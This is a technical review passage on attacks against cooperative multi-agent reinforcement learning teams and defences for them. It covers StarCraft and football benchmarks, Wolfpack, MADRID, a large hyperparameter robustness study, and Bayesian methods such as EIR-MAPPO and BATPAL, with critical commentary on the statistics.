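| 8m | 8 Marines | 95% | 8% |
| MMM | 10 mixed units | 96% | 0% |
| Highway | 3 cars | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection | 1 car | 72% | 28% |

The MMM result is probably the most informative for teams, because all ten members kept their own policies and correct observations yet still lost every battle. This is better evidence of a weakness in teamwork than a test that turns one of five fighters against its side.

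It is less clear how the neutral units disrupted the victims. They may have confused them, as the blocker on the ground did, or simply stood in the way. Hiding the neutral units from the victims' observations, as Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker, would help show which, but Peng and colleagues report no such test. The distinction matters even more in the driving tests, where three hostile cars could box in a victim or brake in front of it. That would trouble a skilled human driver too, so the driving results may show little about flaws in the learned policies.

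Peng and colleagues then retrained a StarCraft team against three fixed attackers. (The text names the battle as MMM, but the caption of the results names another map, 6h_vs_8z.)

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate under attack | 0% | 80% |
| Win rate without attack | 95% | 35% |

The team learned to cope with the attackers but became much worse at the ordinary task. If a share $p$ of battles includes the attackers, the original team wins $0.95(1-p)$ of its battles and the retrained one wins $0.35 + 0.45p$. Retraining therefore raises the overall win rate only if more than about 43 per cent of battles include the attackers.

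Some of this loss may be avoidable. Gleave and colleagues' runner lost its ability to beat a normal opponent when they retrained it against the adversarial blocker alone. With both opponents mixed during training, the normal blocker's win rate rose only from 48 to 57 per cent. The StarCraft team might also benefit from mixed training.

CAMP, a defence designed to resist altered observations, left a single Marine with a 6 per cent win rate under attack in 1m. PATROL, a defence that uses adversarial training for two-player games, raised the win rate to 82 per cent, but it fell to 38 per cent after Peng and colleagues changed the number of attackers and trained them again. They conclude that existing defences fail. That seems slightly too strong for PATROL, since the undefended Marine's win rate was only 4 per cent in the main test.

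### Disturbing the agents that come to help

When an attack disturbs only one agent, its teammates can learn to cover for it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, designed an attack that goes after those teammates next. It relies on the value $Q^{tot}$ that algorithms such as QMIX assign to the whole team's actions, and it works as follows:

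1. **Choose the moment.** A network predicts how the battle would develop. For each of the next 20 time steps, the attacker estimates how much an attack starting then would reduce $Q^{tot}$ in total, and it favours the most damaging moments.
2. **Disturb one agent.** The attacker picks an agent at random and replaces its action with the one that gives the lowest $Q^{tot}$, given what the others are doing.
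3. **Identify the helpers.** The attacker calculates how each teammate's action values would change if the team adjusted to this loss. It selects the $m$ teammates whose preferences would change most.
4. **Disturb the helpers.** For the next three steps, the attacker replaces their actions in the same way.

For the third step, the attacker turns each teammate's action values into probabilities, before and after the adjustment, and compares them:

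$$\text{score}_j = D_{\text{KL}}\Big(\text{softmax}(Q^j)\;\big\|\;\text{softmax}(\tilde{Q}^j)\Big)$$

$Q^j$ holds teammate $j$'s original action values, and $\tilde{Q}^j$ holds the adjusted ones. $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. Suppose a Medivac's probability of healing would rise from 0.3 to 0.8, while a Marine's probability of shooting would rise from 0.60 to 0.62. If each has only one alternative action, the scores are about 0.58 and 0.001, and the attacker selects the Medivac. The attacker thus predicts which teammates will help the first victim instead of waiting to see which ones do.

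Lee and colleagues, who presented the work at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, also built a training method called WALL, in which the team keeps learning while Wolfpack attacks disturb it. They compared Wolfpack with random disturbances and with EGA, an earlier attack that evolves a varied population of attackers, each disturbing one agent at a time. ROMANCE is a training method based on EGA, and QPLEX is a relative of QMIX that combines the agents' values more flexibly. The table gives average win rates over six SMAC battles.

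| Team | No attack | Random | EGA | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 98.7% | 78.6% | 69.6% | 39.4% |
| QMIX with ROMANCE | 97.0% | 87.8% | 87.5% | 59.1% |
| QMIX with WALL | 99.4% | 95.9% | 93.6% | 93.4% |
| VDN | 95.6% | 77.8% | 73.8% | 44.1% |
| VDN with WALL | 99.2% | 94.6% | 94.1% | 91.0% |
| QPLEX | 98.4% | 62.3% | 57.2% | 33.1% |
| QPLEX with WALL | 99.2% | 95.3% | 93.2% | 92.6% |

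Wolfpack took 59.3 percentage points from the ordinary QMIX team, about twice as much as EGA did. The comparison isn't quite even, because every attack could act on the same number of time steps, but Wolfpack disturbs several agents in most of them. In 8m, it had four steps and three helpers, so it could replace $1 + 3 \times 3 = 10$ actions, while EGA could replace only four.

Two of the battles allow a fairer comparison because Wolfpack selects only one helper there. In 3m, with three Marines on each side, QMIX won 31.0 per cent of games under Wolfpack and 66.5 per cent under EGA. In 3s_vs_3z, where three Stalkers fight three Zealots, QMIX won less often under EGA (72.4 per cent) than under Wolfpack (84.4 per cent). Part of Wolfpack's average lead therefore probably comes from the number of actions it replaces.

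The choice of helpers seems to contribute to the damage. When Lee and colleagues changed the attack to disturb the agents nearest the first victim, it did less damage in both battles where they tried this, 8m and MMM.

WALL recovers 54 of the 59.3 points that QMIX lost, or about 91 per cent. In a replay of 2s3z, the attack disturbs the same agents as before, but their teammates now fall back to protect them and the team wins. WALL also outperforms ROMANCE against EGA, although only ROMANCE trained against it. This result is stronger evidence of general robustness than WALL's score against the kind of attack it trained against.

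Attacks during training can be too strong for the team to learn well. In 8m, WALL worked best with three helpers under attack, and the team learned less well with four. Lee and colleagues tested the team against attackers from independent training runs, so it had not met those exact attackers before. A harder test would be to train a different kind of adversarial policy against the finished WALL team, as in the humanoid experiments.

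### Are these attacks more realistic than false observations?

A hostile participant could not carry out the Wolfpack attack through its own actions alone. Each replacement move is legal in the game, but the attacker must override the controls of several team members and know the team's central value function. Wolfpack is therefore more useful as a stress test than as a model of a likely attack.

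The blocker and the neutral agents are much more plausible. They need no access to sensors, networks or weights. The victims' readings are also always physically possible, so a check for contradictory entries would not flag a true reading of a robot lying on the floor.

However, the attacker has to be physically present. A locked warehouse keeps strangers' robots out, and a hostile car can be identified by its number plate. Peng and colleagues found that adding attackers generally made the attack more effective, but warn that too many would increase the risk of detection.

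The attacker also has to practise. Two million episodes on a real road, at an assumed one minute each, would take nearly four years, so an attacker would realistically need a simulator and a copy of the victims that it could run as often as it liked. The attacker may be able to copy a car on public sale by buying one and studying it, but a company's private robots would be much harder to copy. The blind attack by Andam and colleagues needs no practice.

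An attack could stop working if developers update the victims. Peng and colleagues argue that developers of driving systems can't retrain and test a new policy quickly, so an attack might work for some time before they respond.

Defenders may be able to detect an attack from activity in the victim's network. Gleave and colleagues found that adversarial policies produced activity very unlike that in games against a familiar opponent. A monitor could look for such differences, but it might raise false alarms. In humanoid sumo, normal opponents that were new to the monitor produced activity as unusual as that produced by an opponent moving at random.

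## How do testers search for weaknesses and score robustness?

An adversarial policy tends to settle on one trick, as the blocker did when it learned to lie on the ground. To repair a team, a developer needs to know about more of its weaknesses, including those that appear without an attacker, such as when the agents start in an awkward position. Testers find these weaknesses by searching over situations. They also need scores that compare teams fairly, and the largest study of such scores shows how much the scoring method can affect the conclusion.

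### Mapping the positions that a football team plays badly

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) introduced a search method called MADRID and tried it on TiZero, a team that plays 11-a-side matches in Google Research Football. TiZero had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster. *TiZero* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reported win rates more than 30 per cent higher than those of earlier systems, and first place on a public ranking.

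A starting position in MADRID is a list of 42 numbers, the coordinates of the ball and the 20 outfield players. The game's own AI controls the goalkeepers. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells, assigns each position to the cell containing the ball, and stores the worst position found so far for each cell. It does this separately for 51 reference teams, which are 48 earlier versions of TiZero saved during its training and three scripted bots, so the archive can hold up to 8,160 positions.

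"Worst" needs a definition, because a plain search for lost positions would mostly find hopeless ones, such as an opponent alone with the ball in front of an open goal. As *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, an unsolvable test case gives no information about the quality of a policy. MADRID therefore uses regret, the gap between what a policy achieves and what the best possible policy would achieve. Nobody knows the best policy for football, so a reference team $\pi_R$ stands in for it:

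$$\text{regret}(\theta) = V^{\theta}(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V^{\theta}(\pi_T, \pi_T)$$

Here $\theta$ is the starting position and $\pi_T$ is TiZero. In the first term the reference team plays against TiZero, and in the second TiZero takes over the reference team's side and plays against itself. $V$ is 1 if the first-named team scores, −1 if its opponent scores, and 0 if nobody scores within 128 steps (a full match has 3,000). The same shot can go in or miss, so MADRID averages over four repetitions. In the hopeless position both terms are close to −1, so the regret is close to zero.

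The search runs as follows:

1. Fill part of the archive with random positions.
2. Pick a stored position and its reference team, and shift the players and the ball by small random amounts.
3. Estimate TiZero's regret in the new position.
4. Find the cell where the ball now lies. Store the new position if the cell is empty or if its current position has a lower regret.

The grid stops the search from returning thousands of variants of the same mistake. A run of 5,000 rounds took about 8.5 days on one graphics processor and ten CPUs. On random positions the average regret was slightly below zero, because TiZero was the better team there. A version that kept the archive but drew every new position from scratch did about as well as MADRID at first and then fell behind, so building on bad positions already found evidently helps.

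In about 90 per cent of the positions that MADRID generated, a nominally weaker team did better than TiZero. The reference teams scored against TiZero about 70 per cent of the time. Because MADRID searched for positions where TiZero plays badly, these figures are weak evidence of how often it plays badly in a match.

The regret estimates are probably also somewhat too high. Suppose two teams are equally good in some position, each scoring in half of its attempts and never conceding. If each team plays the position four times, luck alone produces a regret of 0.75 or more about 3.5 per cent of the time. If a search tries 30 such positions in one cell, on average one will reach that level by luck, and the archive keeps the highest estimate. Replaying the stored positions with fresh random seeds would show how much of the regret is real.

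### What was wrong with TiZero

Samvelyan and colleagues watched the positions with the highest regret and described eleven weaknesses. In attack, TiZero passed to clearly offside players, shot from narrow angles or while sprinting, hesitated in front of goal, ignored better-placed teammates and failed to run for balls it could have reached. In defence, it left gaps, and sometimes the whole team ran back towards its own goal while its lone attacker had the ball at the other end. The most glaring error was an unforced own goal. One player also sprinted up and down aimlessly.

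The offside passes are odd because TiZero's observations include flags for teammates who may be offside. *Improving Sample Efficiency in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Simulated Football Games* (2025) describes a similar system whose early training follows TiZero's and starts with a series of easier matches with the offside rule switched off. TiZero may have learned to pass under the same conditions, which would have given it no reason to avoid offside players at that stage, but this is a guess.

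Another weakness seems to come from self-play. TiZero's players always sprint, and its defenders try to block an opponent instead of tackling. An opponent who walks with the ball can get past three of them and score. TiZero trained against copies of itself, which presumably sprinted too, so it may rarely have faced a player who walked.

Weak reference teams were useful because even the easy bot passes to the best-placed player, which TiZero is reluctant to do. A strong copy of TiZero might well share that reluctance. Overall, though, the later and stronger copies exposed larger regrets.

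MADRID's main limitation is that its search can start players in formations that could never arise in a match. An own goal from such a formation matters less than an offside pass from an ordinary one, but the regret score doesn't reflect the difference. Starting from positions in recorded matches and limiting how far the search may shift them would be an easy improvement. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any position, so it can't be used directly on a team of physical robots.

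### Cheaper searches

Testing one team can take more than a week of simulation. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) describes a filter called DisQ that discards unpromising starting states before the simulator runs them. It applies to teams in which each agent has its own estimate of future return. Since all agents receive the same reward, their estimates should roughly agree. If one agent's estimate is 100 and another's is 20, at least one estimate is wrong about what the team will do. DisQ runs a state only if the gap exceeds a threshold, and computing the gap takes one pass through each agent's network.

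The study also needed a definition of failure that works in any simulator. One option counts a return $R$ as a failure if

$$R < \mu - k\sigma$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the team's returns over ordinary episodes. With $k = 2$, a gathering team that averages 10 with a standard deviation of 1.5 fails whenever it earns less than 7. To compare search methods, Gross and colleagues instead set the threshold at a low quantile of the ordinary returns, which gives every team the same baseline failure rate.

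In most configurations of four simulators, the states that DisQ selected exposed more failures than random testing or a genetic algorithm, which breeds new test cases from those with the worst results so far. But a gap between robots' expected returns doesn't always indicate a problem, since a robot that sees all its teammates has good reason to expect more than one that sees none. The filter also uses only the first moment of an episode, and, as Gross and colleagues acknowledge, a low return doesn't prove that poor coordination caused it.

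If testers only count failures, a search can score well by finding the same one repeatedly. *FairTest* (2026) therefore also measures how diverse the failures are when it compares its search for learned teams with existing tools. These tools include MASTest, which alters actions at critical moments, and GMT, which uses a diffusion model to generate unusual starting states. Searching for variety as well as failure can also uncover more unique failures. In tests on single agents, *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) found up to 83 per cent more this way in a self-driving task and up to 40 per cent more in a parking task.

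*DreamTest* (2026), also about single agents, gives every search method the same number of simulator runs and excludes exact repeats of known failures. Both rules make sense for teams too, because without them a method may win only because it had the most computing time.

### 82,620 experiments

A search finds examples of failure, but comparing the robustness of two teams requires running both through the same disturbances. Li, Mao and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) appear to have done this on a far larger scale than anyone else in this literature.

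| Factor | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | 5 | Repeated training runs |
| Test settings | 27 | One clean test, 13 of robustness and 13 of resilience |
| Tasks | 18 | Six with robot hands, six with quadrotors, three in traffic, three in voltage control |
| Configurations | 34 | The default, and versions that change one of 15 hyperparameters |

A hyperparameter is a setting that the developer chooses before training, such as the size of the neural network. Each trained team counts 27 times in the total of 82,620 experiments, which implies 3,060 teams. The computing took about 230,000 hours on graphics cards, or about 26 years on a single card.

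The study used three algorithms: MAPPO; HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO meant for teams whose members differ; and MADDPG, which adds random noise to the agents' actions throughout training. The product has no factor for the algorithms, and the paper does not explain how they enter the count.

The description of one attack has a more important ambiguity. The main text says that an attack on one agent's actions replaces them with probability 0.2, but the appendix says the learned version does so with probability 1, which amounts to taking the agent over completely. Anyone comparing a new result with that column should check the code first.

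### Does a good team stay good under attack?

Li and colleagues first asked whether teams with a high clean score also have high robustness and resilience. Under mild disturbance they do, but the correlation weakens as the disturbance does more damage. The decline is close to a straight line, with a coefficient of 0.85 for robustness and 0.76 for resilience (both p < 0.001). These coefficients measure how closely the correlation follows the severity of the disturbance, not the strength of the correlation itself.

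Part of the finding is close to arithmetic, because a disturbance that barely changes the returns also leaves the ranking of teams almost the same. Suppose three teams earn 10, 8 and 6, and a little sensor noise lowers each return by 0.1. Their scores under noise correlate perfectly with their clean scores, although none of them resists noise better than the others. A developer who expects only mild trouble should still train the best team possible. But the correlation doesn't show whether good teams lose less under attack, which testers can only learn by comparing the losses.

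The trend held separately for random, greedy and learned attacks, for altered observations, and for attacks on one agent or on all ($r \geq 0.6$, p < 0.05). For changes to the environment, the coefficient for robustness was 0.99 but not significant, probably because one kind of disturbance and three algorithms give only three data points. Altered actions were the exception, with $r = 0.37$ and p = 0.19 for robustness, mainly because MADDPG teams coped unusually well when one agent's actions were altered. Without MADDPG, the coefficient rose to 0.69 (p < 0.05).

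MADDPG teams did better against altered actions, and MAPPO and HAPPO teams did better against altered observations. Li and colleagues suggest that MADDPG's agents get used to altered actions because noise continues throughout training. That seems plausible, since MAPPO and HAPPO also explore at random early on, but their policies become more deterministic as training goes on.

Robustness and resilience themselves correlated only weakly under large disturbances. A tester can't save half the work by measuring one and assuming the other.

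### Does robustness to one attack carry over to another?

Li and colleagues correlated the effects of every pair of disturbances. If two disturbances hurt the same teams, a developer can learn something about one by testing with the other. Correlations were clearly lower between disturbances of different types (observations, actions, environment) than within a type. An analysis of variance gave $F(2,153) = 9.53$ for robustness and $14.51$ for resilience, both with p < 0.001. Correlations were also lower between attacks on one agent and attacks on all agents, with $F(1,142) = 4.36$ for robustness and $7.00$ for resilience, both with p < 0.05.

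The paper's headings call these disturbances "uncorrelated", but the test shows only that some correlations are lower than others, and the lower ones could still be well above zero.

The degrees of freedom also look strange. They imply 156 correlations in the first test, but 13 disturbances form only 78 distinct pairs. Counting every pair twice would give 156. The second test implies 144 correlations, the size of a full 12-by-12 table that includes each disturbance's correlation with itself. If the tests included these duplicates and self-correlations, the difference between types would probably still be significant in a corrected test, but the difference between one agent and all agents might not be.

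That second result is also hard to interpret because Li and colleagues doubled the budget when they attacked only one agent, so the number of victims and the strength of the attack changed together. A team might cope with small errors everywhere but fail under one large error just because of its size. I would moderately trust the claim about types and treat the claim about scope as a good reason to test both scopes.

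### Which training settings matter?

Li and colleagues then changed one hyperparameter at a time. In 9 of the 18 tasks, these settings affected the scores more than the choice of algorithm did. The table lists the settings with a clear overall effect on cooperation (the clean score), robustness and resilience. Every result in the table has p < 0.001.

| Setting | Effect | Paired t-test |
|---|---|---|
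| Critic learns faster than the policy | Better | t(161) = 10.02 |
| Leaky ReLU instead of ReLU | Better | t(161) = 6.31 |
| Early stopping | Better | t(161) = 6.16 |
| More exploration (MAPPO, HAPPO) | Better | t(107) = 6.64 |
| Generalised advantage estimation, GAE (MAPPO, HAPPO) | Worse | t(107) = 7.44 |
| Parameter sharing | Worse | t(161) = 7.01 |
| PopArt (MAPPO, HAPPO) | Worse | t(107) = 4.84 |

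ReLU is a function inside the network that outputs zero for every negative input, while Leaky ReLU outputs a small fraction of that input. GAE estimates how much better an action was than expected, partly from the critic's predictions. PopArt rescales the critic's targets during training. With parameter sharing, all agents use the same network.

The result is surprising because the last three are standard practice. Li and colleagues checked it with MAPPO on more familiar benchmarks and found that it varied by simulator.

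| Task | Default return | Without GAE | Without PopArt | Without sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 3m | 18.62 | 18.80 | 18.75 | 11.58 |
| Particles, Spread | −27.56 | −26.12 | −31.86 | −27.25 |
| MuJoCo, HalfCheetah with six agents | 19,273 | 6,629 | 8,876 | 28,280 |

Removing GAE reduced the running robot's return by about two thirds but made no difference to the three Marines. Removing parameter sharing reduced the Marines' return by more than a third and raised the robot's by almost half. The Marines are identical and can use the same network, whereas the robot's hip and ankle have different functions. A developer should therefore treat the first table as settings to try.

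Some of the advice also changes when settings are combined. In a regression on the combined settings, Leaky ReLU and switching GAE off both had small negative weights, while parameter sharing had a positive one. Li and colleagues attribute the positive weight to the traffic tasks, where the agents are alike. The faster critic and early stopping still helped.

The p-values are probably too small. The 161 degrees of freedom fit 162 comparisons (18 tasks × three algorithms × three scores). If so, the test treats the same team's cooperation, robustness and resilience scores as independent evidence. It is also unclear how parameter sharing can have 162 comparisons when, according to the paper, HAPPO does not support it.

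### How large are the gains?

For each task, Li and colleagues picked the set of hyperparameters with the best combined score. On average, these settings raised cooperation by 52.60 per cent, robustness by 34.78 per cent and resilience by 60.34 per cent compared with the defaults. They also improved teams trained with ERNIE, a method designed to make teams robust.

These percentages need some care. For single settings, the paper defines the change as

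$$\frac{R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{default}}}{R_{\text{default}} - R_{\text{untrained}}}$$

and the combined gains appear to use the same scale. If an untrained team earns 0, the default team 5 and the new team 7, the gain is 40 per cent. If the untrained team already earns 4, the same two points become a gain of 200 per cent. This helps to explain how a single setting could change robustness by as much as 1,123 per cent in one task.

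Li and colleagues capped extreme values, without dropping them, to keep such cases from dominating the average. This is reasonable, but it means that 34.78 per cent is not a plain average and that a setting that ruins one task looks less harmful than it is.

Choosing the best settings separately for each task is a larger concern. If thirty changes have no real effect and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 10 points, averages over five seeds will have a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, and the best of the thirty will look about 9 points better than it is. The paper doesn't describe confirming the chosen settings on separate seeds, so some of the reported gain is probably luck. A developer with a new task would also have to repeat the search.

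Early stopping has a similar problem. Developers normally save the team as it is at the end of training. In this study, early stopping instead saves the version with the highest sum of cooperation, robustness and resilience, which requires attacking the team throughout training. If the same attacks then produce the final score, an improvement is almost guaranteed. When combined with other settings, early stopping added 13.62 per cent to robustness but only 2.85 per cent to cooperation and 2.48 per cent to resilience. A developer who doesn't know what attack to expect may gain less.

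All three algorithms train policies directly by gradient methods because many of the tasks need continuous control. Li and colleagues name this as a limitation. Their results may not apply to QMIX and similar algorithms, and much of the StarCraft evidence comes from studies of those algorithms.

Tuning is still worthwhile, because even half of the gain in robustness would be large for a change that needs no new algorithm. A paper proposing a new defence should therefore tune the undefended team just as carefully, or the comparison may reflect the difference in tuning instead of the effect of the defence.

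### What should a robustness report contain?

*Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub et al., 2022) proposed a common standard for comparing cooperative algorithms. *RoAd-RL* (2026) offers a shared library for attacks on single agents and leaves teams to future work. The evidence so far suggests that a report on an attacked team should include seven things.

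1. **The clean score.** *RoAd-RL* found that some common defences considerably reduce performance without an attack, as retraining did for the StarCraft team of Peng and colleagues. Where the task has a win rate or a safety cost, the report should give that as well as the return.

2. **A random-noise baseline.** The noise should affect the same agents at the same steps and within the same budget as the attack, so that any extra harm comes from the attacker's choices.

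3. **Matched budgets.** A comparison between one victim and all victims should use the same budget for both, so that only one thing changes at a time. For attacks on actions, the number of replaced actions should match too.

4. **Each agent attacked in turn.** Suppose a gathering team earns 10 without an attack, and 9, 9, 2 and 8 when the attacker targets robots 1 to 4. A tester who tried only robot 1 would report a loss of 10 per cent and never learn that the team depends on robot 3.

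5. **An attacker retrained against the final team.** The improved runner in the humanoid experiments beat the old blocker and lost to a new one. Attacks that helped to choose the settings or the saved version should not supply the final score.

6. **The worst case as well as the mean.** The gathering team's mean under attack is 7 and its worst result is 2. A minimum tends to fall as the tester tries more attacks, so the report should give the number of attempts, and it should replay the worst one with fresh seeds.

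7. **Several seeds.** These should be separately trained teams, since many episodes with one team show only how that team behaves. Episodes matter too. With 32 battles and a true win rate of 50 per cent, the standard error is almost 9 percentage points, and with 400 battles it is 2.5.

Training a separate attacker for every combination of four robots, five trained teams and three kinds of attack means training 60 attackers. A tester who can't train that many should probably drop a kind of attack before dropping seeds, because readers can see that an attack is missing, whereas too few seeds make every number in the report doubtful.

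## Does training against attacks produce robust teams?

The most direct defence against an attacker is to put one into the simulator and let the team practise. Researchers usually write this adversarial training as a max-min problem:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{\hat{\pi}} \; J(\pi, \hat{\pi})$$

Here $J$ is the team's expected return, $\pi$ is its joint policy and $\hat{\pi}$ is the attacker's policy. During training, the attacker keeps learning what harms the current team most, and the team keeps adapting. An exact solution would guarantee the team a minimum return against every attacker the threat model allows. In practice, training moves in small steps and can settle on a poor solution, so the team may be robust only to the attackers it trained against.

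### The price of assuming the worst

Even an exact solution can be a bad policy when nobody is attacking. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* shows this with a small matrix game. Two agents play 100 rounds, each choosing between two actions. In one state they succeed by choosing the same action, and in the other by choosing different ones.

Suppose each success earns one point. Two agents with a fixed convention can earn 100 points. If one of them turns hostile and breaks the convention every time, the other earns 0. An agent that chooses at random averages 50 whatever its partner does, and no policy can guarantee more. The max-min solution is therefore to choose at random, which halves the reward when the partner is friendly.

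M3DDPG (2019), a max-min version of the MADDPG algorithm, was an early attempt to limit this caution. Each agent learns as if all its teammates' actions shift in the most harmful direction, but only within a small budget:

$$\max_{a_i} \; \min_{\|\delta_j\| \leq \epsilon} \; Q_i(s, a_i, \mathbf{a}_{-i} + \boldsymbol{\delta})$$

A real attacker is more likely to take full control of one agent than to influence all of them slightly. The budget is also hard to set. When the *Byzantine Robust* paper adapted M3DDPG to tasks where agents choose from a fixed list of moves, large budgets stopped the team from learning to cooperate at all.

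An agent in the matrix game can do much better if it watches its partner, following the convention until the partner breaks it and choosing at random from then on. With a friendly partner, it still earns 100 points. With a partner that is hostile from the start, it loses the first round and earns an average total of 49.5 points over the other 99, so trusting the partner at first lowers its score by only half a point.

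### Acting on a belief about teammates

The *Byzantine Robust* paper generalises this idea in its method, EIR-MAPPO. Each agent holds a belief about which teammate, if any, is hostile, and its policy takes that belief as an extra input. Half of the training episodes have no attacker. In the other half, an attacker replaces the actions of one of the $N$ agents, chosen uniformly at random.

Let $\theta$ stand for who is hostile and $H$ for what an agent has observed and done so far. Bayes' rule gives the belief:

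$$p(\theta \mid H) \propto p(\theta)\, p(H \mid \theta)$$

In the gathering task with four robots, the starting probabilities are 0.5 for no attacker and 0.125 for each robot. Robot 1 can rule itself out, so the chance that robot 3 is hostile becomes one in seven. Suppose a cooperative robot moves away from the group in 10 per cent of steps, perhaps to get round a pillar, and a hostile one does so in 80 per cent. Each move away by robot 3 then multiplies the odds that it is hostile by 8, and each move towards the group multiplies them by $0.2/0.9$, or about 0.22.

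| Robot 3's moves so far | Odds that it is hostile | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 : 6 | 14% |
| Away | 8 : 6 | 57% |
| Away, away | 64 : 6 | 91% |
| Away, away, towards | 14.2 : 6 | 70% |

At 91 per cent, robot 1 should probably stop following robot 3 and gather with the other two. The last row shows a weakness, since a hostile robot can win back some trust with a single cooperative move.

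To do this calculation exactly, Robot 1 would need the rules its teammates and the attacker use to choose their actions. EIR-MAPPO therefore trains a recurrent network (one with a memory) to estimate the belief from the agent's own history. Training corrects the network's estimates using the simulator's record of which agents were hostile in each episode.

The *Byzantine Robust* paper proves that, as time goes to infinity, a policy based on exact updated beliefs does at least as well under the worst attack as one based only on the starting probabilities. This guarantee is fairly weak because a StarCraft battle may end before the beliefs settle.

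The tests used the matrix game, a foraging task with four agents, and a StarCraft battle in which four Marines, one of them hostile, face three enemies. The battle is a good choice because the three loyal Marines still match the enemy's numbers, unlike the four fighters left in the 2020 attack on 2s3z. The foraging task had collisions switched off so that a hostile agent couldn't simply block the others.

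After training, the researchers froze the team, including its belief network, and trained a new attacker for each agent in turn. They had five trained teams per task, which gave 10 attacks in the matrix game and 20 in each of the other two tasks. EIR-MAPPO came close to the highest return possible under attack in all three tasks (50, 1 and 20) and did about as well as a version that was told which agent was hostile. Without an attacker, it did about as well as ordinary MAPPO.

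Replays of the battle show how the belief helps. In the MADDPG and M3DDPG teams, a hostile Marine walked away and two others followed it, leaving one to fight three enemies. A max-min version of MAPPO without beliefs avoided this but was still deceived in a subtler way. The hostile Marine advanced, two half-healthy Marines retreated as if help had arrived, and the enemy killed a weaker Marine. The EIR-MAPPO team, which used beliefs, kept shooting at one enemy at a time and rotated its injured Marines out of range.

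EIR-MAPPO also withstood false observations, which were not part of its training. According to the paper, a false observation does harm only by causing a wrong action, and the team had trained with wrong actions. RMAAC, a method trained against false observations, did not withstand hostile actions. Its result fits the finding of Li, Mao and colleagues that robustness often fails to carry over between types of disturbance. The comparison between the two methods suggests, though, that training against hostile actions may carry over better than training against false observations.

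### Attackers with unknown goals

EIR-MAPPO prepares teams for an attacker that minimises their reward. A broken robot has no such goal, and an attacker may prefer to do moderate harm without standing out. *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries* (Kazari and Dán, 2026) therefore lets the attacker's type be any number from 0 to 1. Type 0 cooperates, type 1 minimises the team's reward, and each number in between stands for some other goal.

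No team can train against infinitely many types, so their method, BATPAL, groups attackers by how much they harm a reference team trained without attacks. The severity of an attack $\rho$ on agent $v$ is

$$\eta_\rho = \frac{V_{\max} - V^{\pi_0, \rho}}{V_{\max} - V_{\min}^{v}}$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the reference team's normal return, $V^{\pi_0,\rho}$ is its return under this attack, and $V_{\min}^{v}$ is its return under the worst attack on that agent. For 2s3z, Kazari and Dán used 15.3 as the normal return and 4 as the worst. An attack that leaves the reference team with 10 therefore has a severity of $5.3/11.3$, or 0.47. With four equal levels, it belongs to the second.

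BATPAL trains one attacker per level. Each looks for the most harmful policy against the team now in training, but its harm to the reference team has to stay within its level:

$$\min_{\rho} V^{\pi, \rho} \quad \text{subject to} \quad l \leq V^{\pi_0, \rho} \leq h$$

A penalty rises steeply as an attacker approaches either limit. Without the limits, all four attackers could learn the same highly destructive behaviour, and the team would never practise against milder attacks.

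Each agent's belief now covers both who is hostile and how severe the attack is. In 2s3z that makes $5 \times 4 + 1 = 21$ possibilities, including no attacker. The aim is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which every policy is the best one given its agent's beliefs at each point, and the beliefs follow Bayes' rule wherever it applies. The measure of success is Bayesian regret:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\rho}\Big[\max_{\pi'} V^{\pi', \rho} - V^{\pi, \rho}\Big]$$

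This is the average gap between the team's return and what a team prepared for that exact attacker would earn.

Severity measures how much harm an attacker does, so a Stalker that hides and one that misleads its teammates could fall into the same level even though they call for different responses. Kazari and Dán prove that attackers must behave differently if the harm they do differs greatly, but those who do equal harm may still behave differently. Training against four levels of severity therefore doesn't ensure that a team can handle every goal an attacker might have.

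To test this, they used three attackers that the teams had not trained against. ACT minimises the team's reward, while DYN-1 and DYN-2 also try to behave normally enough to escape detection, DYN-2 more so. The table gives win rates in 2s3z, averaged over attacks on different agents. The last column is for a team that, unlike the others, knew the attacker's type and had trained against it.

| Attacker | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | MAPPO | Prepared team |
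|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| ACT | 72% | 35% | 0% | 75% |
| DYN-1 | 52% | 27% | 10% | 83% |
| DYN-2 | 71% | 56% | 38% | 90% |
| The attacker EIR-MAPPO trained with | 38% | 20% | 0% | 65% |

The prepared team won at least 64 per cent of its battles against each attacker tested, so losing a member need not decide the battle for a team that has practised for it. The 2020 attack on this battle had suggested that the team needed every fighter.

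BATPAL won roughly twice as often as EIR-MAPPO against ACT and DYN-1. Kazari and Dán describe BATPAL's regret as near zero in many cases. That description fits ACT but not DYN-1, where BATPAL was 31 points behind the prepared team. In MMM, the battle with ten mixed units, BATPAL won between 82 and 92 per cent of the time against the three unseen attackers, while EIR-MAPPO won between 62 and 80 per cent.

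ACT may not have been a hard test. It is supposed to minimise the team's reward, yet BATPAL won 72 per cent against it and only 38 per cent against an attacker that had trained with a different team. Either ACT didn't train against BATPAL or its training fell well short of the worst case. The paper doesn't report which team's policies were frozen when ACT learned. In either case, BATPAL's worst-case win rate in 2s3z is at most about 38 per cent, and a new attacker might show that it is lower.

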